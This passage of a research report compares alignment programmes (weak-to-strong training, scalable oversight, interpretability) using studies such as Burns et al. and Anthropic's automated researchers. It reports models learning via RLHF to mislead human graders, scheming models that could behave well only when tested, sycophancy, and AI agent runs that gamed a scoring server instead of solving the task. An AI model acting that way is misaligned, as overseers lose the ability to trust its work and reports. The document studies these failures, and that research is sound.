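# Whether to prioritize generalization-based elicitation over scalable oversight and interpretability

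## What problem do the three research programmes share?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Developers build language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, in two broad stages. They first train a model to predict the text in a very large collection, which produces a "base model" with wide knowledge but little tendency to follow instructions. They then adjust the base model with examples and grades. In the most common form of grading, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

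RLHF needs graders who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) describes a case where they can't. An assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code, and no available person can reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses nearly the same example and adds that models already generate vast amounts of code.

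A grader in that position can still rate the code, but only on whether it looks right. Training for higher ratings may then make the code look better without fixing its errors. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the intended task.

Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is in ordinary training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small code model to pass the two simplest tests for each programming problem, a stand-in for the light checks people made in a pilot study. Ten students then had up to ten minutes to judge each program. After training, the students approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often, while the share of correct programs barely rose. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, students accepted 29.6%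 of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. An experiment on reading comprehension had similar results.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code behind these results. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw so little of it that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the text it was given. They fixed these faults in one of the two reading set-ups, but also switched to a newer model and let it reason in writing before answering. RLHF then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were missing their endings, but they did not rerun that training or repeat any of the human studies. The programming figures are therefore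 unreplicated and probably too high.

The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and a commercial case supports this view. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The ratings came from ordinary users rather than paid graders, a difference the critics consider important. The incentive is well established, but it is still unclear how strong it is under careful grading.

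### Three responses

Machine learning normally relies on a labeller who is more capable than the model being trained. In an Alignment Forum post, Ansh Radhakrishnan distinguishes two ways to proceed when this is no longer true. Researchers can make the labeller more capable than the model again, or they can leave the labeller weak and make the model generalize better from imperfect labels. Interpretability adds a source of evidence other than the model's answers.

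Elicitation means getting a model to use or report what it already knows or can do. *Generalization-based elicitation* trains the model with weak labels, labels for easy questions, or no labels, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully when nobody can check the answer. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, training only needs to bring out an ability the model already has.

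In the example of the million lines, an engineer has several options:

- give hurried verdicts on parts of the large program and train on those, hoping that the model does better than its supervisor (weak-to-strong training)
- give careful verdicts on small programs and rely on the result for the large one (easy-to-hard training)
- give no verdicts, and search for the set of answers that the model itself treats as most consistent (unsupervised elicitation).

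A model trained on labels from a fallible grader could learn to report whether the code works, or to report what the grader would say. Both behaviours fit the labels equally well wherever the grader is right. They differ only where the grader is mistaken, and there the labels favour reporting what the grader would say, which is the wrong lesson.

*Scalable oversight* covers methods that help a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model's work. The engineer might ask a second copy of the model to list flaws in the code, or divide the program into pieces small enough to check. In debate, which has drawn much of the interest, models argue against each other before a weaker judge. These methods depend on the task dividing into parts, or on answers being easier to check than to produce. Radhakrishnan adds that the help given to the judge must keep pace with the supervised model's capabilities.

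*Interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does. Its most basic tool is the probe, a simple classifier that detects one property, such as truth, from the model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers as it processes text). The engineer could ask the model whether the code is safe, then use a probe to test whether the activations behind a "yes" resemble those that accompany true statements or false ones. Burns and colleagues adopt a plan in which interpretability is one of the tools used after training to validate that the model is aligned. In that role, it serves as a check on the other two programmes and competes with them only for people and money.

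The three programmes overlap more than these definitions suggest. Some unsupervised methods work directly on activations, so they belong to interpretability as much as to elicitation. For example, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better ways of training on weak labels. One method the agents found starts by fitting a probe to the strong model's activations without labels, to find a direction that seems to separate true from false. The probe does not indicate which end of the direction is "true", so the method takes whichever end agrees with the weak supervisor on most examples. It then gives extra weight in training to the examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree. The paper's baselines for weak-to-strong supervision also include training the strong model to write critiques that assist the weak one, which is scalable oversight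 by the definition above.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" also varies. Anthropic applies it to the whole area of aligning models smarter than people, and treats weak-to-strong training as a proxy for it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) likewise presents training on easy data as a response to "the scalable oversight problem". The phrase can therefore mean either the shared problem or one family of answers to it. Comparing the programmes requires the second meaning, because the first doesn't distinguish between them. Radhakrishnan himself recommends that researchers treat stronger oversight and better generalization as a single research direction, and test any method from one against baselines from the other.

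### Measuring how much a method recovers

Much of the evidence on weak-to-strong training comes as a single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR). It is the share of the distance from a stated floor to a stated ceiling that a method closes:

PGR = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A PGR of 0 means the method does no better than the floor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly (the floor). A strong model answers 75% correctly when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80% when trained on true labels (the ceiling). The PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. Because the ceiling is the strong model's own accuracy after training without errors, and not perfect accuracy on the task, a method can have a high PGR while the model still makes many mistakes. In this example, the model trained on the supervisor's labels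 gets 25% of the questions wrong.

Papers choose different floors, and the choice can change the conclusion about a method. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's score, as in the example. Hase and colleagues use the strong model's score when it is prompted with the questions without any training, and call their version the Supervision Gap Recovered. They chose this floor because an untrained strong model far outperformed a trained weak one in their experiments. Using the weak model's score would count ability that the strong model showed without training as a gain from training.

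If the strong model in the example scores 70% without training, the same 75% result gives (75 − 70) / (80 − 70) = 0.5. If it scores 76% without training, the figure is −0.25 because training on the weak labels lowered its accuracy, although the first formula still gives 0.75. Two PGR values are comparable only if they use comparable floors and ceilings. PGR also becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 62%, a change of one percentage point in accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

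### Sandwiching experiments

Nobody can calculate a PGR for the million lines of code, because the ceiling requires true labels. Researchers therefore study questions whose answers they know, and hide the answers from the supervisor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops an earlier proposal of this kind, called sandwiching. The model sits between non-experts, who understand the task but lack the knowledge to do it or check it reliably, and experts, who have that knowledge. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model with any tools they like, except help from the experts, and stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. The experts then compare the result with what careful expert supervision would have achieved. The researchers revise the method and repeat the exercise, to find methods that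 work at the first attempt without expert correction.

In their own, simpler trial, participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used specialist exam questions. The other used questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

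The trial was small, with five people per task and 100 questions. The researchers dropped one participant from each group who did too well alone to count as a non-expert (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the other four). The participants could talk to the model but not train it, so the result is evidence about helping the judge, and the trial did not test generalization.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. A user with little programming skill directs a model that builds software from plain-language requests, and the expert is involved only at the evaluation. Weak-to-strong experiments are similar but replace the non-expert with a small model, which makes them fast and cheap to run. However, the small model's errors may differ from a human's.

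All such experiments need a subject with known answers, but the most important subjects may have no known answers. Radhakrishnan suggests finding subjects that are equally hard but easier to grade. His example is designing secure cryptographic protocols, which may be no easier than alignment research but on which people have made more progress. Developers could train a model on such a subject with strong supervision and hope that its good behaviour carries over to another subject of similar difficulty. His intuition is that this would be easier than getting good behaviour to carry over from easy problems to hard ones.

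### Two dangers

Bad supervision can cause failures in two ways, and evidence about one may have little bearing on the other. In the first, the model is cooperative, meaning it has no aims that conflict with its developers' aims. Poor labels limit its performance or teach it to give the answer a grader expects. The persuasive wrong programs that Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported would fit this case, since the training reward is enough to explain them.

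The second danger is scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned so that it can pursue other goals. A scheming model could perform well whenever it recognizes a test. It may be able to tell when a question has a known answer, and a sandwiching experiment, which uses such questions, would then give a falsely reassuring result.

Radhakrishnan proposes to assess every method twice, once assuming that the model is cooperative and once assuming that it is scheming. He would use sandwiching for the cooperative case. For scheming, one team of researchers builds copies of the model that try to defeat the method, and a second team has to show that the method still works on those copies. He thinks this test is probably too severe for methods that read activations. The first team can attack those methods only if it is allowed to shape the model's internals, which a real scheming model probably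 could not do to the same extent. He also finds it unclear how to gain much confidence that weak-to-strong methods work on scheming models, though he does not think this rules them out. Burns and colleagues leave scheming out of their plan by assuming that base models are not deceptive.

A developer who intends to rely on AI systems has to deal with both scheming and bad training. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing over nearly all safety work to AI systems, and requires that these systems not be scheming and that they be sufficiently aligned and effective at the key tasks. An honest but badly trained system would fail the second requirement.

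### What "priority" means

Setting research priorities means estimating the expected benefit of an additional researcher or year of funding, given what others already do. This is different from asking which programme is best overall. An indispensable programme might gain little from one more person if enough people are already running its obvious experiments, while a less promising one might gain more because no one has been available to run an informative experiment that needs few resources.

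The kind of effort matters as well as the amount. Wen, Qiu and colleagues point out that an hour a researcher spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier work that depends more on human judgement. They want AI agents to take over problems with a clear numerical score, including weak-to-strong training, which is scored by PGR. To the extent that agents succeed, the case for giving a programme computing power can strengthen even as the case for giving it researchers' time weakens. Researchers can also combine the programmes, so the value of further work on one depends partly on how far the others have come.

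## How well does training on weak supervision work?

Weak-to-strong training dates from 2023, when Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted to study the supervision of superhuman models before any existed. They put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. Most later experiments follow their procedure:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels for half of a dataset, then have it label the other half. This model is the weak supervisor, or teacher. Its labels are usually probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct.
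2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the larger model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling for the PGR, and the teacher's score is the floor.

The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

Results varied widely between tasks. The models answered yes-or-no questions from 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The median PGR on these was above 0.2 even with a very small teacher and a very large student, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move, the PGR could exceed 0.4 when the teacher was only a little smaller than the student. It was close to zero with the smallest teachers, and for any given teacher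 it fell as the student grew.

The third task was reward modelling, in which the models predicted which of two ChatGPT responses a person had preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. This is the weakest of the three results, and it is the most relevant to alignment because RLHF depends on such a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

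"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports partial remedies for chess and reward modelling, the two harder tasks. In chess, the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the largest students, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. For reward modelling, the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing which response people preferred. That added 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR. Some of the gain may not carry over to superhuman models, since people or stronger models had written some of the responses.

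EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, also found the basic effect when it repeated OpenAI's experiment on 25 datasets. On four of them, all its models were already almost perfect, which left nothing to recover. On the other 21, the student always beat its teacher.

### The confidence loss

A student that trains on weak labels learns the teacher's mistakes along with everything else. The most successful remedy that Burns and colleagues found for the language tasks changes the training target, so that the student can keep an answer it is confident of. For each batch of yes-or-no questions, the method works as follows:

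1. The student gives a probability f(x) that the answer is yes. The teacher's label is another probability, f_w(x).
2. The method converts the student's probability into a firm yes (1) or no (0) by comparing it with a threshold t. It chooses t so that exactly half of the batch comes out as yes, because the datasets contain roughly equal numbers of each answer.
3. It penalizes the student both for departing from the teacher's label and for departing from its own firm answer. A weight, α, sets the balance between the two penalties.
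4. The weight starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

In the formula below, CE stands for cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a probability that misses its target, and f̂_t(x) is the student's firm answer:

Loss = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

This is the same as training on one blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the teacher's probability of yes is 0.3 and the student's is 0.8, which is above the threshold, so f̂_t(x) is 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training raises the student's probability slightly. The same happens when yes is the wrong answer, so the method helps only if the student is right more often than the teacher on the questions where they disagree.

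With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. A GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher (GPT-2 dates from 2019) came close to GPT-3.5's performance. With small students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, and on some datasets it did not help. The method also needs a task with few possible answers in roughly known proportions, so it cannot be applied directly to a model that writes code or prose.

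Later tests on open models gave smaller gains. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) compared several methods on three of the same datasets, with Qwen-14B as the student and GPT-2 and a smaller Qwen model as the teachers. The table gives the PGR for ordinary training on weak labels, the confidence loss, and the paper's own selective method.

| Teacher | Dataset | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective method |
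|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science questions) | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (common sense in reading) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases, made almost no difference in one, and made results worse in one. In that case, the GPT-2 teacher answered 64.9% of the BoolQ questions correctly and the student only 62.2%. The same student reached 89.9% when trained on true labels.

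The selective method did best in every row. It trains the student to estimate whether it knows the answer to a question. When the estimate is high, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted so that similar questions receive similar labels. Lang and colleagues used true labels from other datasets to train the classifier that produces these estimates, so the method had information that ordinary training lacks. It also depends on the classifier staying accurate on questions nobody can check. Lang and colleagues found that the classifier carried over to new subjects and harder questions, but all of those questions had known answers.

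### Why a student can outperform its teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues attribute the student's improvement over its teacher to representations it already has from pretraining. If a teacher labels 70% of examples correctly and the student already represents the true answer well, a small adjustment to the student's parameters will fit that 70%. To fit the other 30%, the student would have to learn where the teacher goes wrong, which is harder if the errors follow no pattern that the student represents. In that case, the student learns to give the true answers before it learns to reproduce the errors.

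Measurements of how often students repeat their teachers' mistakes support this account. Larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less often than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to memorize those errors. The confidence loss reduced this agreement further. But students still copied some errors, and they agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right.

The account also implies that the advantage can disappear with more training. In the OpenAI experiments with large gaps between teacher and student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, but finding that point requires true labels. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher on held-out examples, which can be done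 without true labels, gave a PGR about 0.10 lower than stopping at the best point.

Theorists have since reproduced these effects in models simple enough to analyse. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) studied small image-recognition networks on artificial data. When data were plentiful, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but further training could undo the gain. When data were scarce, the student either beat the teacher or failed, depending on the number of examples.

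Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three sources of improvement:

- The teacher may have fitted noise in its own training data, and a student with stronger restraints on its parameters can smooth that noise out.
- The student's restraints may favour the kind of solution that the task happens to need.
- The student may learn the easy features of a task from the teacher and supply the difficult ones from its own pretraining.

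The last of these is closest to the hope behind elicitation, because the labels only have to show the student which task to do.

A student also has to disagree with its teacher to improve on it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the expected difference in error between the two models to how far their predictions diverge. Its analysis suggests that more decisive predictions by the student can help, which fits the success of the confidence loss. The gains can be large in some settings. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes simple networks in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error would cut the student's to about a quarter. With other target functions or stopping times,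 the same networks show smaller gains or none.

These results show that a student can beat its teacher for understandable reasons, but a developer cannot yet use them to tell whether a particular task with human supervisors falls in the favourable range. The kind of error matters most. If a teacher's mistakes are scattered, the truth is the simplest pattern that fits most of the labels. But if a teacher consistently prefers longer answers, "longer is better" may fit the labels more closely than the truth does, and the student can learn it just as easily. In early experiments with artificial errors, Burns and colleagues found that students outperformed their teachers by less when the errors were easy to imitate, although the confidence loss could still help.

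### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their set-up differs from people supervising superhuman models. Both could make their results too optimistic.

First, people's errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's errors. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it becomes good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. Nothing in its pretraining teaches it to predict a small language model's mistakes. Imitating the grader may therefore come more easily to a superhuman student than it did to these students. The finding that larger students copied fewer errors might then fail to hold, or even reverse, with human teachers. The researchers suggest testing this by having, for example, eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest available models.

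The second is that the pretraining data may already contain the answers. Simple science questions much like those in the SciQ dataset probably appear in GPT-4's pretraining data, so the student has already been trained on examples of people answering such questions correctly. There may be no such examples for a superhuman model's most important knowledge, which may make that knowledge harder to elicit.

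Other results in the paper suggest that some of the knowledge was easy to elicit. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the largest models did about as well on many language tasks as models fine-tuned on true labels. In chess, some students trained on labels from very weak teachers played worse than the same model without any training on puzzles.

An experiment with images partly addresses the second concern. The teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that identified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The students used image features from DINO models, which had learned from images without any category labels. With the larger DINO model, the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. With the smaller one, the PGR was 0.58. Weak labels can therefore bring out knowledge that nobody demonstrated to the student. The experiment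 does not address the concern about imitation, because AlexNet's errors are not human errors.

### Errors that more data will not remove

One way to improve on training with weak labels is to have the strong student model correct them first. In *label refinement*, researchers show the student several questions with the weak teacher's answers, ask it to answer a new question, and then train it on its own answers. The examples show the student what kind of answer people want, and the student supplies the content.

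Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, analyse training on weak labels and label refinement. They treat a base model as a mixture of "concepts", such as a helpful persona and an unhelpful one, and assume that alignment changes only how often each concept appears. Under this assumption, both methods leave an error that more data does not remove. In ordinary training, the error remains because the teacher's labels and the base model's own answers are both biased, and mixing them does not generally cancel the biases. In refinement, the strong model has to infer the right concept from the teacher's imperfect examples, and it usually keeps some weight on the wrong one. If that weight is 10%, about one refined label in ten will come from the wrong persona, however many labels the researchers collect.

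They also prove that a better procedure exists. It separates the concepts in the strong model's output, finds the one that most resembles the teacher's labels, and trains the student only on that one. In a small experiment with two personas, with GPT-4o mini as the strong model, ordinary training made the student's answers less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. The new procedure did both. They consider the procedure impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where nobody knows how to separate the concepts. Their conclusion depends on their assumption, but it gives a reason to expect that cleaning up weak labels will not be enough.

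Their test on school mathematics problems agrees with the theory. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from solutions written by weaker models. Refined solutions helped, but not as much as solutions by a more capable model. Burns and colleagues used tasks with yes-or-no labels, which let the student reach the answer in its own way. That difference may matter, because a written solution gives the student every step of the teacher's reasoning to copy.

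### Unfamiliar data

In the original experiments, the teacher learned from one half of a dataset and labelled the other half, so it always judged familiar kinds of examples. People supervising superhuman work would often judge things unlike anything they had learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested this case by training the teacher on one kind of data and having it label another. When a teacher trained on ordinary photographs labelled photographs with added blur, noise or other corruption, the student did worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 types of corruption.

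On three image tests that were more realistic, the student did little better than its teacher. The tests used wildlife photographs from new locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. On average, the AlexNet teacher classified 45.6% of the images correctly, the student trained on its labels 46.8%, and a student trained on true labels 81.2%. The average PGR was about 0.02, and the confidence loss raised it only to 0.03.

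Weak supervision worked better on unfamiliar text. When the teacher rated the sentiment of product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, three pairs of models had PGRs of 0.11, 0.30 and 0.50. In another test, a teacher trained to judge how helpful responses were had to judge how harmless they were. The PGR was 0.22, against 0.23 when the teacher had been trained on harmlessness. However, the student in the unfamiliar case had three times as many training examples, so the comparison favors that case. On this evidence, unfamiliar data can remove all the benefit of weak supervision, but it does not always do so.

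RAVEN, a method from Jeon and colleagues, uses several teachers. The student first trains on the examples where all the teachers agree. As it continues training, it learns how much weight to give each teacher, and it usually gives the most weight to the most accurate one, without seeing any true labels. In the three realistic image tests, RAVEN with three teachers reached an average PGR of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for a plain average of the teachers. The paper reports this relative gain as a 55% improvement, but the student still answered only 51.5% of the questions correctly. The teachers differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt whether this captures the variety of human experts.

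### Anthropic's automated researchers

The highest reported PGR comes from an April 2026 study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, working with Anthropic, in which AI agents did the research. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. Some test examples came from the datasets used in training, and the rest came from two others.

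Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Each agent worked separately and started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of the training examples. The agents could share findings and code, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, their best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In a separate run without different starting points, the agents settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the researchers' best.

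The method mentioned earlier, which combines a label-free probe of the student's activations with the teacher's labels, scored 0.93. In full, it works as follows:

1. *Fit the probe.* The method shows the student each pair of responses in both orders. It fits a probe at each layer by contrast-consistent search, which looks for answers that are consistent with each other, and keeps the layer where the probe fits best. The teacher's labels settle which end of the probe's direction means "better".
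2. *Weight the examples.* Where the probe and the teacher agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidence levels. Where they disagree, it is close to zero.
3. *Train the student.* The method draws a new training set in which examples with high weights appear more often. The student trains on it once, with the teacher's probabilities as labels.
4. *Reward consistency.* The method makes small random changes to the student's parameters and keeps moving in the directions that make its answers more confident and less dependent on the order of the responses. This step uses 200 training examples at a time and no labels.
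5. *Combine the results.* The method repeats the process with 16 random starting points and averages the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

The score in the fourth step multiplies consistency by confidence. Suppose the student gives response A a 90% chance of being better whether A comes first or second. Its consistency is 1 and its confidence is |2 × 0.9 − 1| = 0.8, so the score is 0.8. If the student instead gives 90% to whichever response comes first, its consistency falls to 0.2 and the score to 0.16. This removes a bias towards the first response, but it would not remove a bias towards longer responses, because swapping the order doesn't change which response is longer. The teacher's labels in the first three steps are the only outside guidance about what "better" means.

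### How far the 0.97 carries

The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is weak evidence of the relative ability of people and agents, because the two people spent a week tuning existing methods while the agents spent 800 hours looking for new ones. The result does show that much better methods existed for this pair of models and that agents could find them cheaply.

The 0.97 is probably also too high an estimate of how well the method works. The agents never received the true labels of the test examples, but they could ask for a score as often as they liked. Selecting the best of many attempts favours those that happen to suit the test examples, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues accept that their test set in effect became a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times, but they held out GPT-4 and about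 half of the language datasets while doing so. Some of the agents' runs gamed the scoring instead of solving the problem, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues disqualified those they detected.

Results on other tasks are a better guide. The researchers applied two of the agents' ideas to judging mathematical answers and computer code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic reports that the best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best method tuned by people scored about half as much. The other idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It depended heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code.

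The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far larger than the Qwen student, using Anthropic's training system. The method raised the score on held-out examples by 0.5 points, a gain small enough to be chance. It relied on how strongly the untrained model preferred one response to the other, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences too simply, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

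Anthropic's two accounts of this trial differ on which method was tested. The news post says that the researchers tried the agents' "most effective method", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had failed in production. The technical post says the method tested was one that scored 0.78 on the original task. The technical post is more likely to be right because it is more detailed and describes the method step by step. If so, the failure on Sonnet is weaker evidence against the best method than the news reports suggest, and neither post describes a test of the best method on a model of commercial size.

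No independent group appears to have published a replication by early October 2026, although the code and data are public. The most closely related later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), did not test weak-to-strong training. Its agents, running the newer Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce known faults such as deception and sycophancy, one fault at a time. Success was measured on benchmarks fixed in advance, so the study adds evidence that agents can improve a score that researchers have already defined.

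## Can a model be steered to the truth with few or no labels?

One of the best methods that Anthropic's agents found begins with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that a clear-cut statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. If a model keeps track of truth, something in its activations should take opposite values for the two, and researchers can search for that without knowing any answers. The search works as follows:

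1. Turn each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements. Otherwise the clearest difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Fit a linear probe that turns the activations into a probability that the statement is true: p⁺ for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ for the "No" statement. The best probe is the one with the lowest average loss:

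Loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right-hand term penalizes indecision. Without it, a probe could make the left-hand term zero by outputting 0.5 every time. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives a probability of 0.85 for "yes" in the first example.

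The probe does not show which end of its direction means "true", so Burns, Ye and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. This uses a little information from the true labels, although the paper describes a way to avoid it in principle.

The method was tested on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading questions. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, excluding one model that had already trained on nine of the datasets. Questioning the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for models that favour one answer, and a probe trained on true labels gave 83.7%. The method therefore closed about 24% of the gap between direct questioning and the trained probe, a PGR of about 0.24.

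A test with misleading prompts came closer to the purpose of CCS, which is to find the truth even when a model's answers are wrong. When the prompt opened with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. A CCS probe on the same model scored 83.8% with the misleading examples and 82.1% without them. Most of the other models were not misled, so the evidence that CCS can work on a misled model comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

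### Other features that satisfy the same loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. The loss is zero because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. In the animal example, the probe answers "yes" to every question that mentions an animal and "no" to all the others, regardless of the correct answer.

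The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, and fitted probes to the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on whether a review was positive fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to identify the added word, some perfectly.

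A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion of the review instead of its actual sentiment. Her opinion was hard to ignore, because the prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only after several emphatic repetitions. In a subtler experiment, the prompt stated that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but did not include her answer to the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given. Two other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct answer.

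One of those methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most and does not use logical consistency. It generally gave much the same answers as CCS, so the consistency loss seems to contribute little, and most of CCS's success probably comes from comparing paired statements.

Burns had argued elsewhere that few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what many different groups believe, and each group's beliefs may be as consistent as the truth. Stricter consistency rules would exclude "Banana" and "Shed", but might not exclude a widely held mistake. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have detected only whether the last word of the prompt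 matched the word in Alice's opinion, rather than what she believed. In either case, the probes found the feature that the model represented most strongly instead of the truth.

### Internal coherence maximization

Burns was also one of the researchers behind a later method that searches for labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in June 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. ICM looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another, and then trains the model on them. It gives each possible set of labels D a score:

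U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

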